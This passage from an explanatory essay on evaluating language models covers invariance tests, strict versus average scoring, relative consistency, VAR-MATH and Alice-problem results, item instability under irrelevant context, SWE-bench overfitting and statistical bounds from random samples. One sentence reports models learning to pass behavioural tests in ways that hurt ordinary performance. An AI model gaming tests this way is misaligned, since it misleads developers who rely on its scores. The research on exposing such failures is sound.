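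An evaluator can run an invariance test instead of sampling new values. The test changes an existing question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative should reach the same verdict on "I do not like Mary's favourite movie" if "Mary" is changed to "Maria". The test doesn't need an answer key, because the evaluator only checks that the two outputs match. But a model that calls every sentence negative would pass, so invariance tests are only useful alongside tests of whether the answers are right.

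The change must not alter the correct answer, which can be hard to judge. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added supposedly irrelevant details to word problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They didn't release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar details for 945 questions and found a similar drop.

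Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each detail was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. One of these was a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. It rejected a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three, which might well change his total. On the 117 accepted questions, the three models tested did no worse than without the added detail, within the margin of error.

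Most of the original drop may therefore have been false failures, though this is hard to establish without the original questions. The two models that audited the details often disagreed, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%, but neither selection showed a clear drop. An auditor may also reject irrelevant but tempting details, which are the most likely to mislead a careless solver.

Evaluators can also make a small change that should alter the answer. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives the example of a question asking which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species. A second question changes only "more" to "less", so the correct answer switches from Marsilea to Brabejum. A model that always answers "Marsilea" gets half of the questions right, but never both in a pair.

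A pair is faulty if the change doesn't have the intended effect. For example, if someone replaced "more" with "a greater number of" by mistake, the answer would still be Marsilea, and an answer key that listed Brabejum would mark that correct answer as a failure.

### Test suites that hold out whole functions

A behavioural test suite lists things a model should be able to do and provides tests for each. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), the suites have broad classes, such as negation, each containing narrower functions. One function is that negating a positive statement should make it negative, and one of its test cases is "The movie was not good".

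Some test cases have a known answer, and others are invariance tests, in which a change to the input shouldn't change the output. Suites can also include directional tests, in which a change to the input should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a complaint to a review shouldn't make a model more confident that the review is positive.

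The wording of the cases within a function varies, but the same rule must hold for all of them. Replacing "good" with "perfect" would produce a faulty case, because "The movie was not perfect" could easily come from a favourable review.

No suite can list every function that matters. One suite checks that changing people's names doesn't affect the verdict on a sentence, but has no similar check for organisations' names. To estimate how well a model handles functions that a suite leaves out, Luz de Araujo and Roth train it on all the functions except one, test it on the held-out function, and repeat this for each function. They also hold out whole classes, and all the tests of one type.

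Training on the suite greatly improved performance on functions the model had seen, even on new test cases, but sometimes worsened it on unseen functions. Some models learned to pass the tests in ways that ruined their performance on ordinary data. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence about unlisted functions if the developer trained the model on similar tests. An outside evaluator usually can't retrain a commercial model to check whether its gains extend to unlisted functions.

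### Average, strict and worst-group scores

Related cases form a bundle, such as five variants of one template or the two questions in a pair. Suppose there are *G* bundles with *K* tested cases each, and let x_gk be 1 if the model gets case *k* of bundle *g* right and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the share of all answers that are right:

Average score = (1/GK) Σ_g Σ_k x_gk

In the strict score, the product for a bundle is 1 if every tested case in it is right, and 0 otherwise:

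Strict score = (1/G) Σ_g Π_k x_gk

For the worst-group score, the evaluator divides the cases into groups, which may be larger than bundles, and reports the lowest success rate. If group *h* contains n_h cases and xᵢ is the result on case *i*, then:

Worst-group score = min_h (1/n_h) Σ_{i in h} xᵢ

In a hypothetical test with 100 templates and five variants of each, one model has an independent 90% chance of getting each variant right, so its chance of getting all five variants of a template right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Another model gets every variant of 90 templates right and fails every variant of the other ten. The templates cover ten subjects, with ten templates each, and the ten that the second model fails are the ten on percentages.

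| Expected result | Scattered errors | Ten templates failed completely |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Strict score | 59% | 90% |
| Success rate in the weakest subject | 90% | 0% |

Scattered errors lower the strict score much more than concentrated ones, because one wrong answer fails the whole bundle and further errors in that bundle make no difference. The strict score alone would make the second model look better, even though it can't do percentages at all. The success rate by subject shows this weakness, but a different grouping could hide it, as in the addition example.

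The strict score also depends on how many variants the evaluator tests. For the model with scattered errors, it falls to 35% with ten variants and 12% with twenty, while the other model's score stays at 90%. If a model answers a share p_g of all the variants of template *g* correctly, its expected strict score with *K* randomly chosen variants is the average of p_g^K across templates. A strict score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the bundle size.

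Randomness in the model's answers has a similar effect. Yao and colleagues ask each model the same question several times, then repeatedly draw one answer per variant and average the resulting strict scores. If a model gets each of five variants right in 90% of its attempts, it earns about 59% of the credit for that template, even though the variants are equally hard for it. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main measure but also report the average, which they call the loose score.

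False failures also add up quickly under strict scoring. Zhou and colleagues found that 95.1% of the variants one method produced on GSM8K had correct answers in the key. If the errors are independent, a perfect model would have an expected strict score of only 78% with five variants. At the 87.4% they found on MATH, it would be 51%. The expected scores would be higher if the errors were concentrated in a few bad templates, but an answer key that is accurate enough for average scores may still have too many errors for strict scoring.

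A different problem with worst-group scores is that the lowest of many results is often low by chance. In the example above, suppose the evaluator treats each template as its own group. The model with scattered errors has a true success rate of 90% on every template, but there is a 58% chance that it gets two or fewer of the five variants right on at least one of them. The evaluator could then learn very little about the model from a worst-group score of 40%. Larger groups make the score steadier but may hide a narrow weakness.

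### Early uses of strict scoring

Researchers used strict scoring well before they applied it to variants of mathematics problems. In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) built a system that learns from a few examples how to transform text in a spreadsheet. A user might show that "January" becomes "jan" and "February" becomes "feb", and expect the system to fill in the remaining months. The researchers typically gave the system four examples and tested it on six more, and they gave it credit only if all six were exactly right. This suits the task, because a program that handles only five of the six rows isn't the one the user wanted.

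In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) used a similar rule to test knowledge of concepts. They generated questions from WordNet, a database of how the meanings of English words are related. To show knowledge of trousers, for example, a model should identify them as a garment, as clothing and as consumer goods. Under strict cluster accuracy, a model gets credit for a concept only if it answers every question about it correctly. They used this measure partly to find out whether errors were concentrated in a few concepts or spread over many.

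Accuracy was 14% to 44% lower by this measure than when the questions were scored separately. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the average number of questions per concept ranged from 5 to 11, and larger clusters lower strict scores. A less accurate model will also usually complete fewer clusters, whatever its pattern of errors.

### Judging a strict score against its accuracy

To make strict scores easier to compare, Johnson and Marasović ask how many complete bundles we should expect from a given number of right answers, and work this out for pairs. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 answers right across 100 pairs. If its 40 wrong answers all fall in different pairs, 60 pairs are fully correct, which is the minimum. If they fall two to a pair, 80 pairs are fully correct, which is the maximum. In general, with *n* pairs and *a* right answers, the number of fully correct pairs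 is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2, rounded down.

If the 160 right answers fell at random among the 200 questions, the expected number of fully correct pairs would be 100 × (160/200) × (159/199), or about 64. The probability of exactly *c* fully correct pairs is:

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. The first term counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, and the second does the same for the pairs with exactly one right answer. The power of 2 counts the ways to choose which answer is right in those pairs, and the denominator counts all the ways to place the right answers.

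Relative consistency is the probability that placing a model's right answers at random would produce no more fully correct pairs than the model got. With 160 right answers, a model with 62 fully correct pairs has a relative consistency of 19%, while a model with 67 has 98%. Anywhere from 60 to 80 fully correct pairs is possible, but random placement produces 61 to 67 about 98% of the time, so a difference of five pairs between two equally accurate models can be substantial.

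A model can improve on both accuracy and the strict score while its relative consistency falls. In Johnson and Marasović's example, one model has 130 right answers and 45 complete pairs, which gives a relative consistency of 93.0%. A second has 150 right answers and 55 complete pairs, but its relative consistency is only 37.1% because we would expect about 56 pairs from that many right answers. The second model is still the better one to use. Relative consistency is more helpful to a researcher who wants to know which training method makes a model more likely to get related questions right together.

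They also applied the measure to earlier results. A system that analyses the grammar of sentences and another that answers questions about cause and effect had almost the same strict scores, 17.3% and 17.6%. But the first had an accuracy of 55.3% and a relative consistency near zero, while the second had 40.1% and 97.8%. The first system got far fewer complete pairs than we would expect from its accuracy.

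The calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose a model answers each question independently, with a 95% chance of being right on each question in half of the pairs and a 65% chance in the other half. It will average 160 right answers and about 66 complete pairs. That combination has a relative consistency of 94%, despite the answers being independent.

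## Does checking every case expose weak generalisation better than an average?

Checking cases one by one can reveal failures that an average hides, and researchers have found such failures in several models. But a low strict score doesn't by itself show that a model generalises badly, because a model that makes occasional mistakes on every problem gets one too.

### New numbers in old competition problems

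Yao and colleagues designed VAR-MATH to test whether models that do well on published competition problems can also solve them with different numbers. They worried that models might have seen the published problems and answers in training, or might guess the answers, since many are simple numbers such as 0 or 1.

They started with 40 problems from AMC23, a 2023 American competition, and 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, a harder exam. They turned 86 of these into templates and derived the formula for each answer by hand. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The region consists of four diamonds, each with an area of 2, so the answer is 8. The template replaces every 1 with *a*, which makes the answer 8a². A model that has memorised "8" fails unless *a* is 1.

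The test used at most five variants of each template, which isn't many when a variable can take a wide range of values. If a model fails on 5% of the permitted values, it has a 77% chance of passing all five variants chosen at random. Judging by the number of questions in each set, the 14 problems without templates seem to have stayed in the test as single questions, which makes the strict scores slightly more lenient.

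Yao and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Six have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), three have 32 billion, and the other four are high-capacity models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The 7-billion and 32-billion groups each contain one base model and versions that developers trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The table averages the published scores within each group.

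| Models | Benchmark | Original problems | Variants, average score | Variants, strict score | Share of the drop due to new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AMC23 | 62.5% | 54.5% | 35.5% | 30% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 27.8% | 23.9% | 12.8% | 26% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 6.2% | 16% |
| 32 billion parameters | AMC23 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 41.5% | 29% |
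| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 38.7% | 35.2% | 20.4% | 19% |
| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 22.4% | 20.1% | 11.9% | 22% |
| High-capacity | AMC23 | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 24% |
| High-capacity | AIME 2024 | 87.6% | 83.5% | 73.7% | 29% |
| High-capacity | AIME 2025 | 84.8% | 78.3% | 64.6% | 32% |

Models average lower scores on the variants than on the original problems because the numbers are new. Their strict scores are lower still because they get credit only when every variant is right. On AMC23, for example, the smallest models lost 8 points because of the new numbers and another 19 because of the scoring rule. In every row, the scoring rule accounts for at least two-thirds of the total drop.

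Yao and colleagues' main result is that strict scores fell by 47.9% on AMC23, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These are relative falls, averaged over the six smallest models. The falls are much smaller, at about 15%, 16% and 14%, if we calculate them from the average scores on variants instead.

Models within each group also differ a lot. On AMC23, the base model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9% to 22.7% when the problems were given new numbers, and its strict score was only 2.0%. Light-R1-7B-DS, which had further training, averaged almost the same on the AIME 2024 variants as on the original problems (40.6% against 40.8%), but its strict score was 23.8%.

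Yao and colleagues take the drop in average scores as a sign that models had memorised the published problems. This is plausible, particularly for the base model, but some variants may involve harder arithmetic. Either way, an evaluator can see the drop by averaging over fresh variants, without strict scoring.

### Would the model have failed the unchanged question too?

Suppose a model solves a problem in 80% of its attempts. If an evaluator asks the identical question five times, the chance of five right answers is only 33%. A strict score of 33% on five variants of the problem, where all five answers must be right, would therefore be no evidence that changing the numbers reduced the model's accuracy.

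An evaluator can control for this by asking each original question as many times as there are variants and applying the same all-or-nothing rule. Let a_g be the model's success rate on original problem *g*, let v_gk be its success rate on variant *k* of that problem, and let *K* be the number of variants. If the attempts are independent, the total drop splits into two parts:

mean(a_g) − mean(Π_k v_gk) = [mean(a_g) − mean(a_g^K)] + [mean(a_g^K) − mean(Π_k v_gk)]

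The means are over the problems. The first bracket is the drop we would see if nobody changed the numbers. The second is the drop that must come from changing them, which could make the variants harder on average or make some variants harder than others.

The second possibility matters because models with the same average can have different strict scores. A model that solves each of five variants 80% of the time and one that always solves four but never solves the fifth both average 80%. The first has an expected strict score of 33%, the same as the control, while the second scores zero. The expected strict score is the product of the success rates, which for a given average is highest when the rates are all equal, so uneven performance always lowers the strict score below the control.

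Yao and colleagues don't report an all-or-nothing score for repeated original problems. They may already have the data to calculate one, because they give standard deviations for the original scores.

We can roughly check this for the high-capacity models on AMC23. If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, we could predict its strict score from its average.

| Model on the AMC23 variants | Average score | Strict score expected from scattered errors | Actual strict score |
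|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.6% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| SEED-THINK | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| o4-mini | 98.2% | 91.3% | 93.4% |

The actual strict scores are close to or above the predictions, so there is no sign that particular numbers cause these models trouble. The check is less useful on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 averages 82.3% on the AIME 2024 variants. If its errors were spread evenly across problems, its strict score would be 38%, but it is actually 73.7%. Its failures are concentrated in certain problems, as we would expect when some problems are much harder than others. To find out whether the new numbers matter, we would need its success rate on each original problem.

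### One easy problem, asked hundreds of times

Another way to rule out chance is to repeat every variant many times and compare the success rates. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a very simple problem. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

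The test used four variations with different numbers, none above 7, and each model attempted every variation at least 30 times with each style of prompt. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered about 48% of the questions correctly overall, but its success rate was close to zero on one variation and close to 100% on another. Chance can't explain such a gap, because with the test's 60 attempts per variation, it would rarely move a success rate by more than 13 points.

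GPT-4's average of 48% already suggests that something is wrong, since the problem is easy. But a model that guessed between two answers every time could get a similar average, whereas GPT-4 reliably solved the problem with some numbers and reliably failed with others. Scores also varied widely between variations for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the two other models with averages above 40%. Many weaker models scored near zero on all four variations, so their averages were enough to show the failure.

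Nezhurina and colleagues then checked whether the models were failing at a simpler step. They kept the first sentence of the problem and asked three easier questions: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The third has the same answer as the original question. The swings mostly disappeared, and models that had scored near zero on the original problem did well on these questions. So the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but couldn't reliably combine these steps when the question was about her brother.

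Testing more variations of one problem doesn't always expose weak generalisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the original problem became public. It got nearly all variations of that problem right, so its strict score on that template would have been high. But its performance collapsed on an unpublished version with a very similar structure, which mentions both Alice and her brother Bob.

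Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the public problem was in Claude's training data. To see whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original variations, but it still did badly on the version with Bob. Leaked problems could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

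Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on average, but their scores often still swung widely between variations of the same problem. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on six variations of a simple problem about friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% on this problem and 79.8% on AIME 2024. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 but only 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the harder versions and the friends problem combined, with only small swings, but the researchers couldn't rule out that similar problems were in the models' training data.

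The study covers only a few closely related templates, which its authors call a key limitation. It also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how an average can mislead than of what current models get wrong.

### Steady averages and unsteady items

Reynolds gives three examples to show how much a steady average can leave out. In each, a model answers the same 100 items under two conditions, and its average score doesn't change. In state A, no item's score changes. In state B, the example from earlier, scores rise by 0.20 on half the items and fall by 0.20 on the other half. In state C, no item's score changes, but the model does very badly on ten items under both conditions, with an expected loss of 0.80 on each.

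If δᵢ is the change in the score on item *i* and there are *N* items, we can distinguish state B by calculating two numbers:

Net change = (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ

Item instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |δᵢ|

The net change is zero in all three states. Item instability, which ignores the direction of each change, is 0.20 in state B and zero in the other two. Worst-tail degradation, the average fall among the items that worsened most (usually the worst tenth), has the same values.

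None of these measures can distinguish state A from state C, because they only measure change. Reynolds confirms this with simulated data in which the true values are known. When a model did equally badly on the same items under both conditions, the estimated worst-tail degradation was 0.0013, while the estimated loss on the riskiest tenth of items was 0.7911. To know whether a model is safe to use for a certain kind of request, an evaluator therefore needs the scores on individual items as well as the changes.

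Reynolds uses data from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) to show that state B occurs in practice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on questions from four benchmarks, with about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of made-up words placed in front of the questions. The made-up words contain no information about the answers, so they shouldn't make a difference. Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds calculates a median net change, ignoring direction, of 0.0068 and a median item instability of 0.0678.

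Some of this movement is noise, because a model can fail a question it usually gets right. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and an evaluator compares two sets of 20 attempts, the two success rates will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average even if nothing has changed. Item instability counts all of these chance differences as movement, while an average over many questions is less affected because the ups and downs cancel out.

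To address this objection, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much instability chance alone would produce. They asked each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, using ten different passages twice each. They then drew pretend "before" and "after" groups from only the runs without the made-up words and calculated the instability between the two groups. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the resulting estimate from the observed instability.

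Reynolds's figure of 0.0678 matches the uncorrected values. With the noise subtracted, the median falls to about 0.040. So around two-fifths of the movement was probably noise, but the rest is still nearly six times the median net change. The size of the correction varies greatly:

| Model and benchmark | Observed instability | Expected from noise | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 points | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
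| GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro | 6.7 points | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Mistral Large 3 on GPQA | 13.9 points | 2.6 points | 11.3 points |

A small fall in average accuracy can hide a much larger fall on some questions. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, fell by only 2.1 points. On the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most, the fall was 26.2 points after correcting for noise. Selecting the worst tenth exaggerates the fall, because some questions are in that group by bad luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the fall, which was 29.0 points.

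An evaluator can't use one list of fragile questions for every model. On MMLU-Pro, one model's changes were, on average, uncorrelated with another's. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because two halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73.

*What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) measured how often answers vary between repeated runs. Answers to most tasks never changed, and the most unstable items overlapped between models about nine times as much as chance would predict. This contrasts with the previous finding but is compatible with it, because several models may give unstable answers to the same hard question while irrelevant text makes one of them more likely to get it right and another less likely. Part of the overlap may also come from the infrastructure that runs the models.

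### Do newer models still fail this way?

Item instability persists in the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but most of the evidence comes from tests with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 even a small amount of reasoning, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 81.2% to 87.9% and its instability fell sharply. With more reasoning, the model made far fewer calculation mistakes, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one asked.

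The older claim that irrelevant details sharply reduce models' accuracy on school-level word problems has held up less well. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found no clear drop once an auditor had removed details that might change the answer. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings, since the replication measured average accuracy, which barely moved in most of their tests either.

Training that raises the average can also make the worst cases worse. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, rose from 58.5% to 78.5%. But worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

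### Do gains on one coding benchmark carry over to others?

An average score on one benchmark can also mislead when a developer has trained a model specifically to do well on that benchmark. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* with SWE-bench, in which models fix reported problems in real software projects.

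The researchers took seven public models that had been trained on this kind of work and compared each with the model it was based on. Django, a Python framework for building websites, supplies 46% of the 500 problems in the widely used SWE-bench Verified. The researchers therefore wrote three other tests using Django's code, reasoning that a real improvement in coding would be most likely to show up there. In these tests, a model writes a missing function from its description, completes a half-written function, or finds and repairs a broken one. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming puzzles.

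The extra training raised SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. In the 28 comparisons on the other four tests, scores fell 18 times and rose 10 times. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, improved from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench but fell from 47.4% to 40.1% on repairing functions.

The overall count of rises and falls may hide a small benefit for one kind of task. Six of the seven models improved at writing functions from a description, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. On the other three tests, most models got worse: six at completing functions, six at repairing them, and five on LiveCodeBench.

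Shibaev and colleagues ran each test only once, so they had no control for noise, and they warn against reading much into small differences. Four of the seven models also share a base model. If that base model scored low by chance in its single run at writing functions, all four would appear to have improved. Some of the large falls came from failures to follow the instructions. SWE-agent-LM-7B, one of two models that sometimes failed in this way, dropped from 52.9% to 5.9% at writing functions.

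The researchers also trained two models on each of the three Django tasks. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. In 18 comparisons on tasks they weren't trained on, scores rose in five and fell in 13.

This evidence all comes from narrow training of fairly small open models. Shibaev and colleagues accept that companies' leading models have improved across many kinds of coding, and that their developers usually report results on a wider range of tests. Still, the study gives a good reason to divide the cases by type of task before averaging. Strict scoring on SWE-bench alone wouldn't have revealed that a model had become worse at repairing functions, because SWE-bench doesn't include a test of that.

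### When an average is good enough

An average can misrepresent a model's reliability and still rank models correctly. Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that a ranking requires less evidence than a claim about capability. A ranking requires a test that gives consistent results, while a capability claim also requires evidence that the results hold beyond the benchmark.

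Paul finds that models within comparable groups mostly keep their rankings when questions are reworded, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so if there are no ties, a value above 0.9 means that fewer than 5% of pairs swapped.

Yao and colleagues' results fit this well, even though strict scores were much lower than the originals. On AIME 2024, only two of the 78 pairs among the 13 models change order when we replace the original scores with strict scores on the variants, which gives a tau of 0.95. The agreement is this high partly because some of the models are so far apart that almost any mathematics test would put them in the same order. Among the nine smaller models on AMC23, 4 of the 36 pairs change order.

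The order of the models is much less stable when the task changes. Nezhurina and colleagues list scores for eight reasoning models on both AIME 2024 and the friends problem. In 13 of the 28 pairs, the model that does better on AIME does worse on the friends problem, about as many as we would expect if the two rankings were unrelated. They chose the list to illustrate a mismatch, so it may not be typical. Shibaev and colleagues found a similar reversal between two base models. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench (23.0% to 7.0%) but loses to it at completing functions (43.5% to 60.2%).

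As with ImageNet, rankings can change less than scores. Paul shows how far scores can fall on harder successors to existing benchmarks. The score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the ranking stayed the same. On ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to models, the score fell much further, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which places models in interactive environments.

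A score that low reflects the models of the time rather than a lasting limit. Models also scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in 2025, and later ones reached the 84.6% that Paul reports. But that progress didn't at first carry over to the next set of puzzles.

Paul also compares two models that both score 100% on the same benchmark. By his measure, one is about 40 times as sensitive to paraphrasing as the other. Because their average scores are the same, a buyer would have to test reworded questions to find the difference.

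## How much does a sample say about the untested cases?

Most task families are too large to test in full, so evaluators usually test a sample. If they draw it at random, the result supports a claim about average performance across the whole family, including the untested cases.

### Why a random sample is enough for an average

The two models in the addition example each fail on 13.6% of the million pairs, so a pair drawn at random has a 13.6% chance of exposing a failure in each model. The evaluator doesn't need to know which pairs fail or how the model adds. Wu and colleagues stress that this kind of inference assumes nothing about the model. It only requires the evaluator to draw the cases independently from the distribution named in the claim.

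The size of the family has almost no effect on how much we can learn from a random sample. A sample of 300 sums is about as informative for a family of a billion pairs as for one of a million, because the chance of finding a failure depends on the share of cases that fail.

The failure rate alone does not show which kinds of cases the system fails on. The evaluator has to look at the individual errors to find a pattern, and if failures are rare, the sample may not contain any.

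### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model passes *n* random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *r*, its chance of passing each test was 1 − r, and its chance of passing them all was (1 − r)^n. The evaluator finds the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher rate, so this rate is the upper bound at 95% confidence. It is close to 3/n when *n* is large.

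| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong pairs that may remain in the million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, and no random sample of this kind brings it to zero. If only one pair in the million is wrong, an evaluator who never repeats a pair must test 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

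The 95% describes the method, not the probability that a particular model meets the bound. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, each of which fails on 1% of pairs. About 49 of them will pass all 300 tests by luck, and the 0.99% bound will be slightly too low for all of those.

The bound is higher if the model fails any of the tests. In Reynolds's legal memo example, one defect in 200 gave a bound of 2.35%, while no defects would have given 1.49%.

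### What weakens the bound

The bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Suppose the evaluator draws all 300 sums from pairs of numbers below 500. The model that fails on triple carries then passes every test. The bound of 0.99% is correct for such pairs but far too low for pairs with larger numbers.

Wu and colleagues use total variation distance to limit the error that arises when the tests differ from real use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of cases. When each result is between 0 and 1, the average results under the two distributions can't differ by more than this distance. If the tests and real use are 2 percentage points apart, a bound of 0.99% becomes 2.99%. In the addition example, the distance is 75 points, because every pair in the test has both numbers below 500, but only a quarter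 of pairs drawn from the full family do. The corrected bound is about 76%, which is true but too loose to be useful. An evaluator who doesn't know how the model will be used can't calculate the correction.

Choosing groups after seeing the results also makes the bound unreliable. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on every kind of problem, and an evaluator runs 30 tests on each of ten kinds. The chance that any given kind has no failures is only 4%, but the chance that at least one of the ten has none is 35%. An evaluator who picks out a group with no failures and reports the 9.5% bound for 30 such tests will therefore often report a bound that is too low. Reynolds warns against a similar move, in which a firm responds to a failed test by redefining the covered cases to include only the requests the application handled well.

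An evaluator who wants bounds for ten groups to hold together with 95% confidence can fix the groups in advance and require 99.5% confidence for each bound. Bounding a group's failure rate at 1% then takes 528 tests without a failure, instead of the 299 needed at 95% confidence.

A third problem is that variants of the same template tend to pass or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two variants of one template, and suppose that different templates give independent results. With *G* templates and *K* variants of each, the variance of the average score is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for GK independent tests, because each result is correlated with the K − 1 others from its template. The number of independent tests that would give the same precision is:

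n_eff = GK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If 300 variants are made from 30 templates, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 variants are equivalent to 300/5.5, or about 55, independent tests. If the model gets all 300 right, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5.3% using 55 tests, instead of 0.99% using 300.

This bound is approximate, and the evaluator has to take ρ from earlier results because a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it. A more cautious evaluator can count each template as a single test. If the 30 templates are a random sample and the model gets every variant right, the bound is 9.5% whatever the correlation.

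Making more variants of the same templates hardly helps. If results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, 30 templates are equivalent to at most 60 independent tests, however many variants are made, while 300 templates with one variant each are equivalent to 300. At the same correlation, the 5,000 variants that GSM-Symbolic makes from 100 templates would be equivalent to about 196.

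### Many environments at once

A company might sell the same assistant to hospitals, banks and schools, which each make a different mix of requests. Wu and colleagues call each distribution of cases an environment. They ask how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate the model's failure rate in all *m* environments, with every estimate within ε of the true rate.

If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests needed is of the order of m/ε², where m is the number of environments and ε is the margin. For 50 environments and a margin of 5 percentage points, m/ε² is 20,000. The formula ignores constant factors, so it shows how the number of tests grows but doesn't give an exact figure.

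In the proof, each environment consists of a single question, and a separate coin toss sets the model's probability of getting it wrong to either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. An estimate within ε of the true probability shows how the coin landed, but requires on the order of 1/ε² attempts at the question. Attempts at one question provide no information about the others, so the evaluator needs that many attempts in each of the *m* environments. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't reduce this number. Estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment doesn't reduce it either, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment that is.

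Testing can require far fewer cases when the environments overlap. Suppose 50 customers each use a different half of the million sums, and any two halves share many sums. A random sample from the whole million will contain useful cases for every customer.

Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with the χ²-radius. Let pᵢ(z) be the probability of case *z* in environment *i*, and let q(z) be its probability in the distribution from which the evaluator draws the tests. The χ²-divergence between the two is:

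χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ_z q(z) × (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

It is zero when the environment and the tests have the same distribution, and it becomes large when cases that are common in the environment are rare in the tests. The χ²-radius *V* of a set of environments is:

V = min_q max_i χ²(pᵢ‖q)

In words, the evaluator looks for the test distribution that suits all the environments as well as possible, and the radius is the divergence that remains for the environment it suits worst. (Strictly, *V* is an infimum, because there may be no single best distribution.)

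For the 50 customers, the evaluator can draw evenly from all million sums. Each sum a customer uses is then twice as likely for that customer as in the test, and the sums the customer doesn't use have probability zero. The divergence is 1 for every customer, so the radius is at most 1, however many customers there are. If the 50 customers had no sums in common, the evaluator would do best to give each a fiftieth of the tests, and the radius would be 49.

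The evaluator can estimate all the failure rates from one set of tests by reweighting the results:

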